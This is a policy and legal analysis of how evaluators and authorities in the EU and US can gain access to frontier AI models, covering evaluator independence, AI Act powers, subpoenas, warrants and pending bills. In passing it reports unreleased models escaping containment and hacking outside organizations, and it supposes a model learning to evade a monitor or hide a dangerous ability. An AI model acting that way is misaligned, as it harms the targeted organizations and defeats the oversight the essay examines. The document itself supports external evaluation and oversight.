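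### Who pays the evaluators, and who writes the rules

Evaluators who depend on a company may become reluctant to criticize it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points to Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level jobs paying around $400,000, and predicts that an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the company instead pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they depend on it for their income. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, and argues that embedded bank examiners are effective only because the government requires banks to accept them.

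Transluce has taken no money from the developer for its pilot, but this solves only part of the problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a less direct connection, in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluation groups, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, worked for OpenAI and then a philanthropy before leading Guidelight, one of the groups in the AI Evaluator Forum. The paper is about whether the public can reasonably trust these groups, and it doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding to please a funder. METR applies a similar test of public trust in its own conflict-of-interest policy.

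One possible solution is to fund evaluators the way the US funds its nuclear and bank regulators. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and the OCC charges the banks it supervises. A company that dislikes a report still has to pay. Frontier developers could pay a similar fee to a public body that hires or assigns the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

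Karpf also charges that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already follows. He accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine. A rule can help one company and still be good, but the benefit is a strong reason not to let that company write the details. The European Commission has begun some of that work. Its *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, where experts will discuss what evaluators should see, what developers may redact, and whether individual evaluators should rotate.

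These objections to private evaluators don't support waiting for suspicion. Investigators who arrive after a tip may come from the same small groups, with the same funders and the same hopes of a job. If anything, worries about capture favor permanent government inspectors, although Davis-Besse shows that they can fail too. The better arguments for waiting are security and cost.

### How routine access changes the need for compulsion

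An evaluator who has spent a year inside a developer knows what is normal there. Suppose a monitoring system usually flags 200 suspicious actions by AI agents each week, and the number falls to 20 after the developer starts using a new model. The new model may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid the monitor. A resident evaluator can notice the drop and ask to see the unflagged actions. An evaluator who arrives later has to reconstruct what was normal from the developer's records.

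If the developer refuses, an authority can demand those particular records instead of everything the company has. Routine access can therefore make compelled access rarer and narrower, but only if someone tells the authority. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's safety committee. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take serious unresolved concerns to a government body too. Without such a channel, an authority might have to wait for a public report that the developer has already had a chance to redact.

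A developer that grants access voluntarily can also narrow it or end it. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to withdraw when the evaluators are close to finding it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

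If an authority could compel access because a developer stopped hosting evaluators, but not because it had never hosted them, the safest choice would be never to start. The NRC avoids this problem by making baseline inspections compulsory for every nuclear plant. A similar law for frontier AI would require every developer to host evaluators and give them access to its monitoring systems, internal test results and relevant staff, even without any suspicion. The authority would still need specific grounds to go further, such as searching private messages or copying the weights.

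## What must European authorities show before they demand access?

The European Commission can demand a frontier model's weights without first showing that the model is probably dangerous or that its developer probably broke the law. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to give reasons and to ask for access that suits its purpose, but sets no minimum level of suspicion. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, and exercises it through its AI Office. By early December, it had sent developers many questions but had not announced a demand for access to any model.

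The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the class generally includes frontier models. An investigation could follow the steps below, though the Commission may skip some.

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What it can then do |
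|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Nothing | Ask questions that the developer may decline to answer |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for the information, usually to check compliance | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation for compliance (Article 92) | Too little information from earlier requests | Demand access to the model |
| Evaluation for systemic risk (Article 92) | A model in the systemic-risk class and a risk to investigate | Demand access to the model |
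| Urgent interim measures | Urgency and an apparent breach of the Act | Keep the model off the market for now |
| Risk mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Require safeguards |
| Fine (Article 101) | A finding that the developer broke a rule intentionally or negligently | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

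### Dialogue and requests for information

In its guidance, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers where these discussions aren't enough. The law doesn't require this policy. Under Article 92, the office "may" hold a structured dialogue before it requests access, so a developer can't insist on one.

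Before August, the office could ask for access but not demand it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in the spring, but that a Commission spokesperson could only promise to get access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed" once the power to demand it began. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies on July 31, after their models had hacked outside organizations.

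Article 91 lets the Commission require the documents that the Act makes developers keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a particular company. It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026.

Accounts of those requests differ slightly. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on August 26, says only that the Commission acted that week. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training.

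Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. The Commission asked these developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, named no companies but said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

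The next requests did respond to particular events. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* summarizes the questions, which covered every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission's scientific advisers contributed questions after a meeting on October 9, so some questions may have gone out later than dpa-AFX's report suggests.

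*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. That judgment alone didn't allow the office to demand access for a compliance check, because Article 92 refers to information gathered through formal requests. The replies to the October requests do count, so if the office finds them insufficient too, it can demand access to the models.

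### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, they can send it a "qualified alert" when they have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They must describe the facts and explain their reasons.

"Reason to suspect" is the closest the Act comes to a suspicion threshold for frontier models. But it limits when the panel may send an alert, and the Commission can act without one. The Commission sent the October requests after two serious incidents, apparently without an alert.

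In 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year before its own powers began, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But the panel's members only took up their posts on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so there was nobody to send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

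The panel does not appear to have sent an alert since. The Commission's account of its November meeting mentions discussions of cyber risk, loss of control and other dangers, but no alert. However, the panel may have sent one that the Commission kept confidential.

### The two grounds for demanding access

The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the exact wording:

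- to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient"
- to investigate "systemic risks at Union level" from models with systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel"

Neither ground contains a probability, and neither uses a criminal-law standard such as reasonable suspicion or probable cause.

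The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has is insufficient, but the developer need not have done anything wrong. Suppose the office asks whether a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks is capable of carrying them out. The developer sends every test transcript it has, and all of them show refusals. The office still doesn't know whether the model has the capability, but might find out by fine-tuning it. That seems to be enough to justify an evaluation, although the Act doesn't define "insufficient" and no court has interpreted it.

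The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without showing that earlier answers fell short. The law says it may do so "in particular" after an alert, which makes an alert the leading example of a reason to investigate. Other reasons, such as a whistleblower's report, could also justify one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the alert as though it were the only ground, which makes the power look narrower than it is.

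The Commission must request access in writing and state the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. A developer can challenge weak reasons in court, but the Act doesn't say how much evidence has to support them.

### What the Commission can ask for

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted two weeks before its powers began. Access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can include:

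- queries through a software interface
- internal access and source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, which would presumably cover reading activations and steering

The Commission can also ask for every level of access the developer gives its employees. Companies have promised embedded evaluators the same access, and the AI Office is separately exploring the use of such evaluators.

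The regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" means working with them on the developer's machines or taking a copy. The Commission must settle this in each decision, which has to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The regulation also doesn't list training data or staff messages. Employee-level access might include some of these, and the Commission can request others under Article 91. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff, according to Fortune (2026).

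A developer is not allowed to comply in a way that makes the evaluation impractical. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which can greatly affect how long an evaluation takes. For example, 100,000 runs of ten seconds each take about eleven and a half days one at a time, but less than three hours with 100 running at once.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The regulation doesn't require a neutral party to keep a log instead, so there may be no record if an examiner copies files.

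### Experts and secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out.

A strict reading of independence could leave few people to choose from. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which has an agreement with OpenAI. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but a developer could reasonably ask whether someone in that position is independent enough to examine OpenAI or one of its competitors.

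A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. So the regulation requires stronger proof from a developer who wants an expert removed than from the Commission when it demands the weights.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Article 78 of the Act also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when they no longer need it. None of these rules specifies a security level. An expert with ordinary office security should fail the Commission's assessment if the job involves a copy of the weights, but the Commission decides what is adequate.

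If the Commission opens a case that could end in a fine, the developer can see the evidence after it receives the preliminary findings. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see unredacted documents containing other companies' secrets. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, that person and the developer must both tell the Commission.

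### Interim measures, corrections and fines

The Commission can demand access without first opening formal proceedings. It can also temporarily keep a model off the market before proceedings open if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. To do so, it needs a "prima facie finding" of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows one.

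Longer-lasting measures require more evidence. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. If the developer offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

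Authorities therefore need less evidence to demand access than to impose the measures that may follow it. This makes sense because the evidence for those measures is often inside the model. But the Act treats access as a preliminary step even when it involves the weights, and leaked weights could do more lasting harm than a short suspension of sales.

Under Article 101, a developer who refuses access can face the same maximum fine as one who breaks the Act's main rules. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives this maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing access, 1% or €7.5 million, which conflicts with Article 101.

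The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. It normally has five years from the breach to act, and a request for access restarts that period.

### Does proportionality work as a threshold?

EU authorities must act proportionately even where a law doesn't explicitly require it. A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, there must be no less restrictive measure that would achieve it equally well, and the burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit. The regulation's requirement of "appropriate" access applies this principle to evaluations.

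Proportionality considerably limits the form of access the Commission can demand. For example, the Commission can't justify taking a model's weights to check its filters, since it could test them through an interface. Even when the Commission is looking for a hidden ability, it would find it hard to defend taking a copy of the weights unless it could show why neither fine-tuning on the developer's servers nor a secure enclave would be enough.

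The proportionality requirement limits how the Commission may examine a model much more than when it may start. Suppose one investigator sees a 2% chance that a model conceals a dangerous ability, and another sees a 60% chance. The least intrusive reliable test is the same in both cases. The strength of the suspicion matters only when a court weighs the burden of access against its benefit, and courts usually leave authorities some room for judgment on technical questions. A severe enough danger could justify access even if the suspicion is very weak.

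Judges may still ask for more than the Act does. EU competition law offers a precedent, since the Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it orders a surprise inspection of a company. In *Nexans v Commission* (2012), the EU's General Court annulled the part of an inspection order that went beyond high-voltage cables, because the Commission had such grounds only for those. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely.

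These precedents fit a compliance check fairly well, because it also concerns a possible breach of the rules. They fit an investigation of systemic risk less well, because a model can be dangerous even when its developer has broken no rule. Even if the courts applied the competition standard here, authorities would need factual grounds but would not have to show a particular probability.

### Where the power may fall short

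As of December 6, 2026, the Commission appeared not to have used Article 92. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

Those proceedings would test whether the Act applies to models that aren't yet on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and both companies' models had escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews the exemption covers such testing. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen, however, considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could argue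 that the incidents count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in the systemic-risk class. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, however, the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another company's servers arguably does affect people's rights, though the recital was probably written with less dramatic uses in mind.

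The Commission therefore has a strong legal position when it demands access to a released model, but could face a long court case over an unreleased one. The developer might replace the model several times before the judges ruled. This is a serious weakness if the greatest dangers arise from internal use.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Fortune reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Reading the replies of more than 30 companies could occupy much of the present staff before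 anyone examined a model.

Most frontier developers are based outside the EU. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, and a foreign company generally has to appoint a representative there. But the Commission can't seize model weights stored in California. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it or restrict its sales in the EU. Those penalties put strong pressure on a company with many European customers, but little on one that never offers the model in Europe or would rather leave the market than hand it over.

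### Source code and surprise searches

The AI Act has stricter rules for access to source code when an authority investigates a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

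An authority that wants a hiring tool's code thus has to try less intrusive methods first. The Commission has a similar but looser duty when it checks a frontier developer's compliance, and no explicit duty of this kind when it investigates a systemic risk. The difference is defensible if delay is more dangerous with a frontier model. But a frontier model's weights are also worth far more to a thief than the code of most hiring tools. EU lawmakers could have written a last-resort rule for frontier models, as they did for hiring tools in Article 74(13).

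Criminal investigators follow different rules. On February 3, 2026, French authorities searched the Paris offices of X, Elon Musk's social network. Prosecutors had opened a preliminary investigation in January 2025 into suspected manipulation of X's algorithm, and later widened it to cover Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes involving the chatbot Grok. In such an investigation, French police generally need the occupant's consent or a judge's order to search. The judge must name the suspected offense and give the facts that make the search necessary.

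French prosecutors must suspect a crime, while the AI Office need not, but prosecutors can arrive without warning. Neither Article 92 nor Regulation 2026/1755 provides for a surprise search of a developer's offices. The Commission sends a decision with a deadline, which gives a dishonest developer time to delete messages or prepare a safer version of the model. A criminal search would preserve records better, though a sales office in Paris may hold no model weights. Mistral would be more exposed to such a search than OpenAI or Anthropic because its headquarters are in Paris.

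The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers and has had no legal power to force access.

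## What must US authorities show before they demand access?

No US law specifically entitles officials to inspect a frontier model. They must rely on general powers of investigation, and what they must show depends on the power they use. An agency can demand documents just to check that a company is obeying the law, while police who want to search its servers need good reason to expect to find evidence of a crime there. Courts developed these standards before frontier models existed, and no court appears to have ordered a developer to give the government a frontier model's weights.

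Most of the limits come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The table lists the powers roughly from easiest to hardest to use. Warrantless inspections come late because they need a special law, although inspectors acting under such a law may not need to suspect anyone.

| Power | What the authority must show | Leading case | What it could mean for a model |
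|---|---|---|---|
| Agency subpoena | The information is relevant to an investigation within the agency's powers | *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) | Incident reports, test results and messages; weights if they are relevant |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | A plausible claim, then a relevant and proportionate request | *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), on the claim | Records, and tests on the model under a judge's supervision |
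| Administrative warrant | Evidence of a violation, or a neutral plan for choosing whom to inspect | *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967); *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) | Scheduled on-site reviews, if a law authorized them |
| Inspection without a warrant | A closely regulated industry, and a law that limits the inspectors | *New York v. Burger* (1987); *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) | Surprise visits, if a law first regulated developers closely |
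| Criminal search | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) | Agents copying a developer's servers, possibly including weights |

### Subpoenas and the FTC's investigation

In the 1940s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices and then demanded reports on how they were complying. The producers called this a fishing expedition, but in *Morton Salt* the Supreme Court said an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand only has to be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and reasonably relevant.

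The FTC now uses civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. It can issue one to a company if it has reason to believe the company may have information relevant to unfair or deceptive conduct, even if it has no reason to believe the company is guilty of such conduct.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent these demands to OpenAI and Anthropic after their unreleased models had hacked websites. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, having already sent such demands to people at other AI companies, according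 to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An executive can refuse to answer a question if the answer might be incriminating, but a company can't withhold its documents for that reason.

The reported demands don't mention weights, but the FTC could probably ask for them, since its rules treat electronic files as documents. If a company advertises that its model can't help anyone break into a computer, and internal messages suggest that staff knew otherwise, a test of the model without its filters would be clearly relevant. The FTC would find it harder to justify testing a model that only the developer uses, because it would have to connect the model to an unfair or deceptive practice in commerce.

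If a company still refuses a demand after asking the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Judges usually side with the agency, but they can refuse a demand that would seriously disrupt the business. A developer could argue that putting a copy of its weights on a less secure government network would do much more harm than such a disruption. The judge might then order a test on the developer's own machines instead. The developer is therefore more likely to change the form of access than to prevent it.

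### California's lawsuit as a route to evidence

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could also learn what happened inside the company through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side can require the other to produce evidence.

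In federal court, a plaintiff needs a plausible claim to get discovery, and the Supreme Court held in *Iqbal* that "nothing more than conclusions" isn't enough. California can point to an attack that OpenAI has acknowledged. A state that only suspected a model of hiding an ability would have more trouble stating a plausible claim.

The plaintiff's requests then must be relevant to the case and proportional to its needs. Judges consider the importance of the issues, who already has the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic files, which could include a model. Discovery can be very broad. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations in the copyright cases, although the company argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant.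 Judges can also restrict how the plaintiff handles the developer's secrets, as in the New York Times inspection.

California's state courts give trade secrets extra protection. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), plaintiffs who blamed an accident on a defective tire wanted the company's rubber formula. The court required them to show specifically why they needed the formula to prove their case, and found that they hadn't. Under that test, California should be able to get the logs of OpenAI's agents and records of how the company monitored them. The weights would be harder to get, because the state can probably show poor containment without them. But if OpenAI argued that nobody could have predicted the agents' behavior, the state would have a good reason to run its own tests on the same version of the model.

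Discovery can take years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. California's attorney general doesn't have to wait for discovery and can issue subpoenas before suing, under a standard much like the one in *Morton Salt*.

### Inspections with and without a warrant

Under a subpoena, the company collects the evidence itself, but an inspector who enters the building can search for it. In *Camara*, a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector into his apartment without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but didn't require him to suspect a violation in that apartment. The city could justify an inspection with reasonable general standards, such as the age of the building or the time since the last visit.

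*Barlow's* applied this to workplace safety. The owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal inspector, whose agency had selected the business without receiving a complaint. The Court required a warrant, but said the agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a neutral plan. For frontier AI, a plan to inspect every developer above a computing threshold once a year might be enough. An official who picked one company after a public argument with its chief executive would have a much weaker case.

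These rulings limit an inspector's power but don't create it. Congress would still have to authorize an agency to inspect AI developers, as it has for workplaces.

Businesses in closely regulated industries receive less protection. In *Burger*, police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a New York law aimed at car theft, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court allowed the inspection because junkyards were closely regulated, and it set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest, surprise must be necessary for the regulatory scheme to work, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to substitute for a warrant.

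The Court limited this exception in *Patel*. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule, 5–4, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

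Frontier AI wouldn't easily qualify as a fifth closely regulated industry. The Court found that hotels don't pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and the government could argue that frontier models do. But developers don't yet face the kind of detailed federal regulation that gun dealers do, so Congress would probably have to regulate them much more closely before courts could uphold surprise inspections.

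*Patel* also offers a way to deal with a developer who might destroy evidence. If police reasonably suspect that a hotel owner will tamper with the register before a judge hears the owner's objection, they can guard it until then. An AI law could similarly let an authority freeze logs and saved versions of a model immediately, and let a judge decide who may open them.

### Probable cause in a criminal search

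In *Gates*, the Supreme Court defined probable cause as a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place, given all the circumstances. Finding evidence doesn't have to be more likely than not, and courts have declined to put a number on the standard. Police in Illinois had received an anonymous letter that accused a couple of dealing drugs and predicted an unusual trip to Florida. Investigators confirmed much of the trip before they got a warrant. A tip from an unknown employee could likewise be enough if investigators had confirmed some of the details.

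Investigators need evidence of a crime, and building a dangerous model isn't in itself a crime. US hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so if a model breaks into one against its developer's wishes, there may be nobody to charge. Prosecutors would have a more familiar case if they had grounds to believe that an employee had lied to federal investigators or deleted records.

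Agents with a warrant can copy electronic files and sort through them later. They don't have to try a subpoena first, and the company gets no warning. But the warrant must describe what they may take. A warrant for messages about a concealed incident shouldn't cover the model's weights, though a warrant for evidence of what the model could do might cover them. Grand juries can also subpoena documents without probable cause, so prosecutors may get most of the company's records without a search.

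### When the government has to pay for a secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted at other times, when Monsanto had no such promise.

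Under *Monsanto*, a developer would have a weak claim if officials examined its model and kept the results secret, and a much stronger one if they promised confidentiality and then gave its training methods to a competitor. The company's usual remedy is compensation afterward, which may not make up for the loss once a rival has the secret. Compensation could also be expensive for the government, since the secrets in a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars.

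Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 requiring tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each brand, and allowed officials to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked the law as an uncompensated taking before the state had published any lists. A law requiring access to frontier models would be safer in court if it specified who may see developers' trade secrets and what they may do with them.

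### What state laws let officials see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials reports about frontier models but no right to examine them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For model weights, the law mainly requires developers to explain how they protect them.

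*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that under the law the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules, because legislators who act too early may entrench bad policies and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

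The checking is the less developed half. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also warn that the law will need to deal with AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct stake in the law. One works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report works at OpenAI.

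An official who has only a summary can compare it with the company's other statements but can't rerun the test. Still, the reports could lead to deeper access. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. If a whistleblower shows that a published claim was false, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and demand the unredacted version in discovery.

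New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but it won't have a general right to take a model's weights. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. If Illinois follows California on access, its officials will depend on companies' disclosures too.

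### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the most direct way to obtain a model's weights. Under their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would run a testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Every developer of such a model would have to take part and provide, on request, any materials "necessary to carry out the program", which could include code, training data and weights.

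The department wouldn't have to suspect anything before demanding access. It would test for dangers such as loss of control, use by foreign enemies and scheming, using attacks at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. It would also arrange classified tests by outsiders where feasible. A developer who refused to cooperate could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

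The duty to cooperate would also cover unreleased models. The bill defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that trains a model and keeps it for internal use, so it would avoid much of the uncertainty that the European Commission faces over such models. The fine would be the only penalty that mattered to such a company. At the minimum rate, a company with $50 billion in annual sales could refuse for about four years before it owed as much as the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales.

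The bill's only limit on what the department could request is that it be "necessary". The bill doesn't require the department to try a structured interface or a secure enclave before taking a copy of the model, and it sets no security standard for storing that copy. The department has long experience with secrets, since it runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. A better bill would still specify how the department must protect the weights and let a developer propose a safer test.

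The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It went to the Commerce Committee, and committee member Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that Blackburn might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry could stop it.

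The hacking incidents gave the sponsors a new argument. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the November election and warned against smothering innovation. Wider Senate talks had also stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican senator then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Unless Congress passes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

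### How voluntary is federal testing?

Without such a law, federal officials mostly test models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI institute in August 2024. Earlier, in October 2023, President Biden had ordered developers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to report safety test results for their most powerful models and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. When Trump signed his own testing order in June 2026, Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", O'Brien (2026) reported.

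The White House finished the testing framework for that order by August 1 but wouldn't reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So the public can't tell what a developer agrees to by taking part, or whether officials ask for more than the framework allows.

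Officials have also influenced who else gets to use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organizations could try their most capable hacking models. In July, CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for those choices. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

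In September, the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The government says it wants to secure US systems before partners get the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). That is a sensible precaution with a model that may be able to break into those systems. But earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which gave the company a strong reason to comply.

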